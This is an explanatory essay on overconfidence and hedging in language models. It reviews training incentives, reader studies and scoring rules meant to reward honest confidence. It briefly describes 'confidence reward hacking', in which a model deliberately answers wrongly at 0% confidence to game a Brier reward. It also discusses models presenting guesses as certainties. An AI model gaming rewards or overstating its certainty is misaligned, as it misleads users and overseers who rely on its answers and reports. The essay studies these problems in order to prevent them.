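Models might give confident wrong answers even if no rater or judge penalized hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the capital of Mauritania. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. The researchers argue that most evaluations work this way and therefore reward guessing. They repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

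*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives MMLU-Pro, GPQA and WildBench as examples. The first two, both widely used multiple-choice tests, have no "I don't know" option. WildBench scores answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. It gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but its criteria suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor made-up details.

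Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive when the program gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards often harm calibration because they don't penalize guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B this way raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence.

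These incentives explain guessing better than they explain the lack of hedging. A grader that scores only correctness gives full marks to a correct but hedged answer like "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", so a model can hedge its guesses without losing points. The scores can still penalize hedging if the grader is an AI judge that rejects hedged correct answers, as GPT-4o did with about a fifth of them in the EMBER benchmark.

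Hedging could also decline for a good reason. If a model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, training it to get more answers right will reduce its hedging even if tone doesn't affect the reward.

Optimization itself seems to make models more certain. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's probabilities for the first word of its answer became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of concentration in Tülu 3 by asking it 22,267 factual questions at each stage of its training. They called an answer confident if the average probability of its tokens (words or parts of words) was at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from their results.

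| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO on preference pairs | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

(A three-token answer with a probability of 0.95 for each token has a probability of only 86% overall, so even a calibrated model would get some of these wrong.)

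The number of confident errors increased at every stage. The preference stage accounted for 46% of the total increase, and two stages that don't use preference pairs accounted for the rest. Even the preference stage's share may not come from a bias about tone. Huang and colleagues argue that DPO has no built-in limit on how far it widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whatever the reason for the choice. When they capped the gap in long training runs on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. But a cap would also limit how much training amplifies a bias in the labels, so this result doesn't rule out such a bias.

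The paper's exact numbers are uncertain because its tables are inconsistent. One table lists 1,768 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, while another lists 924. The tables are also inconsistent on whether tuning made some models more or less accurate.

Training recipes matter too. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often all ten were alike. This happened on 4.0% of questions with Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO on a single dataset, but on 0.5% with Tülu 3, which had more varied preference data. So the sharpening that Huang and colleagues found in Tülu 3's short factual answers may be hard to see in other kinds of answers.

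So the bias against hedging probably explains little of the guessing and an unknown share of the rise in internal certainty. It better explains the confident wording. A model can be too sure of an answer and still write "I think", and the reward models in the earlier experiments directly penalized such phrases, which a reward for correctness alone doesn't do. But a model could also have picked up this wording by imitating the base model's training text and the example answers used in fine-tuning, which may contain mostly plain statements.

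A good test would train two copies of a model on reward models that differ only in their penalty for hedging, then count the hedges in each copy's answers. Leng and colleagues ran a similar test using numerical confidence ratings, but their corrected reward model favored appropriate confidence instead of being neutral. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces inflated confidence ratings to a small set of components inside instruction-tuned models, proposes comparing those components at each stage of training. That could show when the inflation appears, but not which feature of the reward caused it.

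### When training adds hedges

Preference training can also make a model hedge more, if the labels favor it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences from an AI judge. Across three tests for made-up details, four kinds of hedge, including "appears to be" and "possibly", rose from 1,497 occurrences before training to 3,045 after. The share of responses with at least one hedge also increased.

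The researchers conclude that the model learned the judge's preference for hedging. When a judge checks captions for things that aren't in the picture, as in ClaimDiff-RL, it makes sense for it to score "appears to be holding a cup" above a flat claim. The same training method can therefore suppress or increase hedging, depending on what the scorer checks for.

Sensitive questions may have a similar effect, though the evidence is indirect. Hedging on these questions often means presenting both sides to stay neutral. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of questions about human rights, uses the word this way. Raters don't consistently dislike this kind of caution. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an AI agreed to change the subject during a discussion of slavery and received scores of 90 and 59. One rater could have found the reply tactful and another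 evasive.

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that GPT-4's answers on topics such as justice and drugs stayed neutral no matter how emotional the question was. Llama 2 13B Chat, the model that seemed unusually assertive for its quality, answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making it might be illegal and that some recipes may contain harmful ingredients. Command, which was not trained with RLHF, gave a recipe. Both findings are consistent with training making models blunter about facts and more guarded about anything risky, but neither study compared the same model before and after preference training.

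### Unhedged errors in 2026

*Wrong with Confidence*, from November 2026, measured how often current open models hedge without being asked. The researchers asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Most of the wrong answers had no explicit hedge, but only 2.1% contained a strengthener such as "definitely". Nearly all the other unhedged errors fell into a middle category for plain statements and mild qualifiers like "likely" or "generally". We would expect this pattern from a penalty for doubt without a bonus for certainty, but also from a model that simply writes like an encyclopedia. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

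The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but this difference is too small to be much use. Given one wrong and one right answer at random, someone judging by the wording would correctly identify the wrong one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When a question lacked the detail needed to answer it, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they didn't hedge their wrong guesses significantly more often than their wrong answers to complete questions.

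Recent measurements of frontier models mostly cover confidence that researchers asked the models to state. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit of AI agents from six labs, found that the agents stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). The share fell to about 50% after a provisional review of the scoring reclassified some of the wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

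Calibration seems to be improving in some model families. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), the calibration error fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models listed, at 0.067, though a human tester did better. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344. Developers can evidently train models to report their confidence fairly accurately when asked, but this kind of benchmark doesn't show whether those models express doubt without being asked.

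Putting the right amount of doubt into words is a separate problem. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions from another system and had them choose phrases such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain" to describe them. The models were fairly consistent but poorly calibrated, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't fix the calibration. Most of the nine were small, but the result suggests that a model can misstate uncertainty even when it is given the correct figures.

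## What readers do with confident wrong answers

The open models in *Wrong with Confidence* left about three quarters of their wrong answers unhedged, and people who read such answers often can't tell them from right ones. In experiments, people relied on plain statements about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. Hedges made them more careful, but a hedge on a right answer can make readers less likely to trust it. Models aren't good at hedging only their wrong answers.

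### How a plain guess misleads

Someone who asks a model for a fact can rely on the answer or look it up elsewhere. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains g points, relying on a wrong one costs l points, and looking it up scores zero. If the answer has a probability p of being right, relying on it gains pg − (1 − p)l points on average, which is more than zero when

p > l / (g + l)

If a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right one would do good, it makes sense to rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, as it might be with the dose of a medicine, the answer should be more than 90% likely to be right. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is therefore good enough for a pub quiz but not for the medicine. Readers who can't judge the answer itself have to estimate this probability from something else, and the wording may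 be all they have.

Suppose a model gives Nouakchott and Nouadhibou about equal probability of being the capital of Mauritania, and answers "It's Nouakchott". The answer is correct and doesn't state the model's confidence. But people usually admit when they're guessing, so a reader will take the missing hedge to mean that the model wasn't guessing. That belief is false, and the reader will have the same reason to trust the next unhedged guess.

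A reader who knew that the model never hedged wouldn't be misled in this way, because a missing hedge would mean nothing. So whether unhedged guesses mislead people depends on what they take the lack of a hedge to mean.

### The trivia game

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI agent called Marvin helped people answer questions about the capitals of obscure countries, chosen so that participants would have to go by Marvin's wording. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on him or look up the answer later. They relied on him close to 90% of the time when he used strengtheners or plain statements, and about 10% of the time when he used weakeners. They were split on phrases of middling certainty. The researchers conclude that people read a plain statement as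 a confident one, and they recommend that models use plain statements only when they are confident.

The other three versions each had 25 new participants and lasted 50 rounds. Participants saw Marvin's full answer and got feedback after every decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a participant who always relied on Marvin, or never did, would end with zero points.

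In the calibrated version, Marvin put strengtheners on right answers and weakeners on wrong ones throughout. The overconfident Marvin also put strengtheners on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and the underconfident Marvin put weakeners on five right ones. Both were calibrated for the remaining 30 rounds.

Participants with the calibrated Marvin made the right decision 97% of the time. Those with the underconfident Marvin were right 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 98% after that. Those with the overconfident Marvin were right 76% of the time at first and improved only to 86%.

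Five of those 20 answers had misleading markers, so anyone who followed the markers exactly would have scored 75%, and the 76% doesn't show that participants were especially gullible. The 86% is more worrying, because following the markers in the last 30 rounds would have given a perfect score. The early mistakes also seem to have affected how participants read hedges. They relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in what appears to be the calibrated version, even though all the hedged answers were wrong.

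It's not clear why overconfidence did more lasting damage. Both kinds of mistake left participants one point short of the best decision, since trusting a wrong answer scored −1 instead of 0 and looking up a right one scored 0 instead of 1. But only trusting a wrong answer took points away, so participants may have remembered it better.

The groups were small, and the stakes were only points in a game. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out spammers, which may have removed some of the people Marvin misled most.

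The damage might also fade with practice. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people can learn through repeated experience how to interpret an AI's confidence, adjusting both how much they trust the AI in general and how much weight they give its confidence signals. But to learn this, they need to find out when the AI was wrong, and people who don't check a chatbot's answers may never find out.

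### What people think models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used real answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, whereas Marvin was fictional and his answers were a few words long. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, based on token probabilities. They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

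One of their measures, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
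| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities helped indicate which answers were wrong, but readers got little of this information from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at spotting the wrong answers.

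In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence with no reasons.

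Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. No participant saw a full set of matched explanations, so this is a simulation, but it suggests that readers can use verbal hedges when the hedges are informative.

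The matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model (33% versus 39%). Warning readers that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one, so the warning is most useful to those who can look things up or ask someone else.

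### Confident explanations and missed errors

A confident tone can also make readers less likely to report mistakes in an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a scenario with a picture. Some explanations were sound. Others skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by swapping individual words, such as "possibly", "likely" and "definitely", and asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

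| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers reported significantly fewer errors when the tone was confident than when it was neutral, but tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust. So strengtheners can themselves cause harm, at least in explanations, even though raters and judges rarely reward them.

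The percentages in the table appear to include the sound explanations. Participants reported errors in 39.4% of the explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, an average of about 58%. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and including these lowers the average to about 48%, much closer to the figures for the three tones. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so the confident tone probably made participants miss some real errors too.

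Participants who missed the flaw in an explanation trusted the system almost as much as those who had read a sound one, with average trust scores of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed the flaw gave it 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing the flaw lowered their trust, because people who already distrust AI may read more critically. Readers may also depend more on tone for moral questions than for factual ones, because moral questions have no reference answer to look up.

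### When hedges appear at random

*I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that hedges can help readers even when the hedges give no clue to which answers are wrong. In the preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong.

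In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

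The group that saw personal hedges agreed with the AI significantly less than the group that saw no hedges, and answered significantly more questions correctly. The group that saw impersonal hedges didn't differ significantly from either group, so the experiment doesn't establish that personal wording works better.

The random hedges probably helped because participants trusted the system far too much. Without hedges, they agreed with it 81% of the time, although it was right only half the time, so any reason to be careful was likely to improve their answers. The personal hedges also seem to have made participants warier of the system in general, since those who saw them were about as accurate when the AI's answer was unhedged (73.6%) as when it was hedged (75.7%).

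Random hedges would be less useful if the AI were more accurate. In the personal-hedge group, hedging an answer reduced participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and increased it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, hedging at random would lower participants' accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. These thresholds are very rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and ignore any general increase in caution.

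Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Developers competing for users therefore have a reason to avoid these hedges, even though they led to the most accurate answers of any group with AI help. People may take hedges more seriously when they ask about their own symptoms, which nobody in this experiment did.

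### When hedges appear on wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) compared hedges that always fell on mistakes with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from a set of similar pieces, but the person can't see which one it picked. The 210 participants, all in the UK, read the conversations and decided whether to accept GPT-4.1's moves, only 36% of which were right.

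One group saw GPT-4.1's original messages. Three others saw the same messages with a precise description of the piece GPT-4.1 had picked. For one of these three groups, the researchers added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they added the same hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. A fifth group saw the original messages and the puzzle board.

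| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

Participants who saw only the original messages accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. The precise description helped, even though the messages sounded just as confident, because participants could compare the description with what the person had asked for.

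On the wrong moves that the researchers chose to hedge, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge added. On the wrong moves that the model's uncertainty picked out, it fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. The model's uncertainty also led to hedges on 13 right moves, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. (Poelitz and colleagues didn't test that last difference for significance.)

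Unhedged mistakes may also have become slightly more convincing. Participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's uncertainty didn't flag, compared with 56% when no moves had hedges. The difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if readers took a missing hedge as a sign that the move was right.

The model was hardly better than chance at flagging its mistakes. Of the 42 moves it flagged as uncertain, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The experiment therefore compares perfectly placed hedges with nearly random ones. A model that could recognize some of its mistakes would presumably produce results somewhere in between. Participants judged recordings, so they couldn't ask the AI questions as they might in a real game.

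A well-calibrated model can still hedge in the wrong places, since even a model that always states the same confidence can be calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. The paper cites an average AUC of 0.79 for a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings, so models can identify their errors to some extent, but far from perfectly.

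A model could hedge those doubtful answers instead of withholding them, which would let readers check them. But readers who can't check them may reject many right answers, as they did in the puzzle game. Hedges can warn people not to trust a system too much, but how well they help people choose which answers to trust is limited by how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

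### Readers in other languages

The participants in the trivia game and in the experiments by Steyvers and Kim were all in the United States, and those in the puzzle study were all in the UK. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended the work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In a task like the first version of the trivia game, they showed bilingual participants questions in English and in their other language, so they could compare how the same people responded to hedges in both.

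Participants relied heavily on confident answers in all the languages, but their response to hedges varied. They were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in everyday Japanese, so a hedge may seem less like a warning. GPT-4o, when prompted to include an epistemic marker, also hedged more in Japanese than in any of the other languages. Rathi and colleagues found that readers' tendency to ignore hedges cancelled out the caution that the extra hedges should have produced.

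Terranova and colleagues found no significant difference in how much confidence Japanese and English readers saw in the least certain phrases. Japanese readers may see just as much doubt in such a hedge as English readers do, but treat it as politeness when they decide what to do. Italian and Hindi speakers did see more confidence in these phrases than English speakers did. Each language had only seven to ten annotators, so these comparisons are tentative.

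Trusting a confident answer is also riskier in some languages than in others. When GPT-4o marked an answer to an exam question as certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of this gap comes from its lower overall accuracy in Mandarin, where it answered about 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% in English.

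## How a scorer should treat expressions of confidence

Most of the scorers in these experiments penalize hedging, but it's less obvious what they should do instead. They could ignore expressions of confidence and judge only the facts, or they could reward confidence in right answers and penalize it in wrong ones. Researchers use both standards, and a scorer that meets one can fail the other. In training, a score that ignores hedges doesn't punish them, but it also gives a model no reason to hedge honestly.

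### Two standards

*Marker invariance* means that a verdict on correctness stays the same when only the epistemic markers change. If "It's Nouakchott" is correct, so is "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", and a judge that only compares replies with a reference answer should accept both. It should reject "It's Nouadhibou" with or without a hedge. EMBER's judges failed this standard when they rejected correct answers that were hedged.

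The *conditional standard* says that confidence should raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. The ordering that Fein and colleagues used to test reward models is one version of it:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and +U means that the answer includes an expression of uncertainty. From best to worst, the four answers about Mauritania would be "It's Nouakchott", "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou" and "It's Nouadhibou". (The reward models they tested usually put the last two the wrong way round.)

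For length, Fein and colleagues use a standard closer to invariance, under which making a right answer wordier shouldn't cause it to lose to a wrong one. It makes sense to treat confidence differently from length, because a hedge, unlike extra words, gives information about whether the answer is right.

Giving a hedged wrong answer more points than a plain wrong one violates marker invariance if the points are supposed to measure only correctness, but it meets the conditional standard if they are supposed to measure the answer's overall quality. Fein and colleagues' ordering, as written, also allows ties, so a scorer that ignores hedges satisfies it. To reward honest hedging, the scorer has to give the plain and hedged versions different scores, at least when the answer is wrong.

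### A model that is 60% sure

Suppose a model correctly estimates that its answer has a 60% chance of being right. It can claim to be certain or say that it's 60% sure. The table shows how many points each choice earns on average under three ways of scoring.

| Score | Claims certainty | Says "60% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus 0.2 for hedging | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, whatever the wording | 0.60 | 0.60 |
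| Brier reward | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The fixed penalty subtracts 0.2 points for a hedge whether the answer is right or wrong. A model trained on this score should therefore learn never to hedge, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

The invariant score gives the model no incentive to express one level of confidence over another. In RLHF, two versions of an answer with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, so this score would not train a model out of stating its guesses flatly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call a reward like this weakly proper, because reporting one's true confidence scores as well as reporting any other level.

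The *Brier reward*, which comes from weather forecasting, is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, claiming 100% confidence scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or 0.60 on average. Claiming 60% scores 0.84 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one, or 0.76 on average. The average is higher because the model loses only 0.16 on each right answer and gains 0.64 on each wrong one.

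Honesty is the best strategy at every level of certainty. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the average reward for stating c is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability.

The Brier reward has a serious flaw if it's the only reward. A model could answer "Paris", say that it is 0% sure, and earn the full point for being wrong as predicted, which beats the 0.76 for an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. Adding a point for a right answer prevents it. Leaving out the constant, the reward becomes

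y − (c − y)²

An honest attempt now scores p² on average, or 0.36 for the model that is 60% sure, while the deliberate mistake scores zero. But the confidence term mustn't outweigh the point for correctness. If it counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 for an honest attempt and would again do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

In this combined reward, the verdict y should be marker-invariant, and the reward as a whole should follow the conditional standard. If the verdict isn't invariant, the scoring rule can lose most of its incentive for honest confidence. Suppose the judge rejects a fifth of hedged right answers, roughly as GPT-4o did in EMBER, and makes no other mistakes. The average reward for saying "60% sure" drops from 0.36 to about 0.22, barely more than the 0.20 for claiming certainty.

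### Why the right order isn't enough

A score can meet the conditional standard and still reward exaggerated confidence. One example is 1 − |c − y|, which uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference. More confidence still raises the score of a right answer and lowers the score of a wrong one. But the model that is 60% sure averages 0.52 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.60 if it reports 100%. Tan and colleagues note that a published training reward based on a similar absolute difference isn't a proper scoring rule.

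What matters is how much a hedge costs when the answer is right compared with how much it saves when the answer is wrong. Call these amounts a and b. Hedging pays on average when (1 − p)b is greater than pa, or

p < b / (a + b)

For hedging to raise the model's expected score whenever the model is less than 75% sure, it must raise the score of a wrong answer by three times as many points as it lowers the score of a right one. For a threshold of 90%, it must raise it by nine times as many.

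Grading scales for AI judges can easily get this wrong. Take the honesty prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, with its sensible order of 1 for a confident error, 2 for a hedged one and 3 for "I don't know". Suppose a judge continues the scale in equal steps, with 4 for a hedged right answer and 5 for a plain right one. The averages are then:

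| Response | Average grade | At 40% sure | At 50% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 + 4p | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Hedged answer | 2 + 2p | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model does best on average by answering plainly when its confidence is above 50% and by saying "I don't know" when it is below. A hedged answer is never the best choice, even though hedged errors score higher than confident ones. If a confident error scored −1 instead of 1, hedging would be the best choice between 50% and 75%.

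Preference pairs make this harder because they record only which answer won. Raters who followed Fein and colleagues' ordering perfectly would choose the plain version of an answer whenever it was right and the hedged version whenever it was wrong. If 60% of the answers were right, the plain version would win 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that couldn't tell which answers were right would then learn a fixed penalty of 0.41 points for hedging, just as if the raters simply disliked hedges. A better reward model could learn which version should win in each case, but the pairs don't show how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one.

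Perfect raters don't guarantee a good score. Developers who want honest hedging have to set the reward's penalty for confident errors themselves.

### When a direct answer is better

Scorers should not encourage as much hedging as possible, because readers have limited attention and needless qualifications make it harder to notice the one that matters. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add caveats when the answer is simply yes or no. In one of Horn's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 rejects a "literal claim" but finds a weaker version plausible. Horn says this pattern appears constantly and has little to do with whether the claim is true. This is one user's impression, but a model can pick up hedging as a habit too.

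Hedging everything is also uninformative. Suppose a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 25% sure of the other half, and both estimates are accurate. If it said "60% sure" every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its Brier reward would average 0.76, compared with 0.88 if it reported its actual confidence.

Hedging on a well-known fact is also miscalibrated. A model that reports 60% confidence when its actual confidence is 99% loses 0.15 points under the Brier reward, the same as one that reports 99% when its actual confidence is 60%.

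All of these are reasons to discourage hedges that don't match the model's uncertainty, but they don't justify a fixed penalty for hedging, which lowers the score as much for a useful warning as for an empty one. A cap on the number of hedges, like the one in ClaimDiff-RL, limits clutter but doesn't account for how many of the claims are doubtful. It seems better to use the confidence score for misplaced doubt and a separate wordiness criterion to mark down answers that use three hedges where one would do.

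Developers who think that false certainty does more harm than needless doubt can choose a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence more heavily but still rewards honesty. Tan and colleagues analyze one such rule, which gives c points for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that is 80% sure still scores best on average by saying 80%, but it loses about twice as much by saying 90% as by saying 70% (0.039 points against 0.019).

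### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks answers much as Fein and colleagues do. A confident right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI adds that this ranking doesn't mean models should avoid expressing uncertainty.

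The document's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences. The Brier reward, by contrast, gives a trivia question and a question about the dose of a medicine the same weight unless the developer weights the medical one more heavily.

OpenAI illustrates the ranking with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a program computes from a text. A model may well have memorized the hash of "hello" because it appears all over the web, but it can only guess the rarer hash of "gremlin" unless it has a tool to compute it.

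| Text | Answer | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | Right hash, stated plainly | Compliant |
| "hello" | Right hash, with "If I remember correctly" | Minor issue |
| "gremlin" | "I'm not sure", with advice to use a tool | Compliant |
| "gremlin" | Wrong hash, with "I believe" | Violation |
| "gremlin" | Wrong hash, stated plainly | Violation, marked as worse |

A longer answer about "hello" is also compliant. It recommends using a proper tool, but explains that the model recalls this hash because it appears so often in programming tutorials. So OpenAI accepts some qualifications of a right answer, and seems to object only to those that add doubt without giving the user useful information.

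In another OpenAI example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer separates what reports suggest from speculation and mentions that neither company has confirmed anything. An answer that says only that it's hard to say is a violation. OpenAI also recommends rounding uncertain numbers. If the model isn't sure how many species of large animals have gone extinct, "over 100" is compliant and "127" is a violation. Rounding expresses doubt without phrases like "I think", so a test that adds or removes such phrases would miss it.

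In practice, it is less clear where "no answer" belongs in the ranking. For a difficult maths problem, OpenAI gives the grade "minor issues" both to a model that tries two approaches and admits failure and to one that offers a flawed solution but points out an assumption it's unsure of. A model commits a violation if it says the problem is too hard without trying to solve it, or if it confidently gives a wrong solution. A scorer that gave every "I don't know" the same middling grade would reward models for giving up too early.

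OpenAI also asks models to express doubt in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. The Brier reward is calculated from a probability, so a scorer would have to decide what probability "I think" conveys, and readers disagree about that. Small misreadings lower the reward only slightly, though. If the model means 60% and the scorer reads 70%, the average reward falls by 0.01, compared with 0.16 if the model claims certainty.

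The way developers measure compliance also has to preserve the ranking. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7 using a short rubric, and an answer counts as compliant only if the median of five grades is 6 or 7. This is a reasonable way to count violations, but it doesn't distinguish bad answers from worse ones. A wrong hash for "gremlin" is a violation with or without "I believe", so a model would presumably fail either way and gain nothing by adding the phrase.

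The overall results aren't much help on hedging either. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, but the test has 596 prompts for 225 separate points in the document, fewer than three per point. Guo and Wolfe describe it as a low-resolution view.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values and omits much of the earlier detailed style guidance. One of the values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That value rules out presenting a guess as a certainty, but it doesn't by itself determine how many points a confident error should lose.

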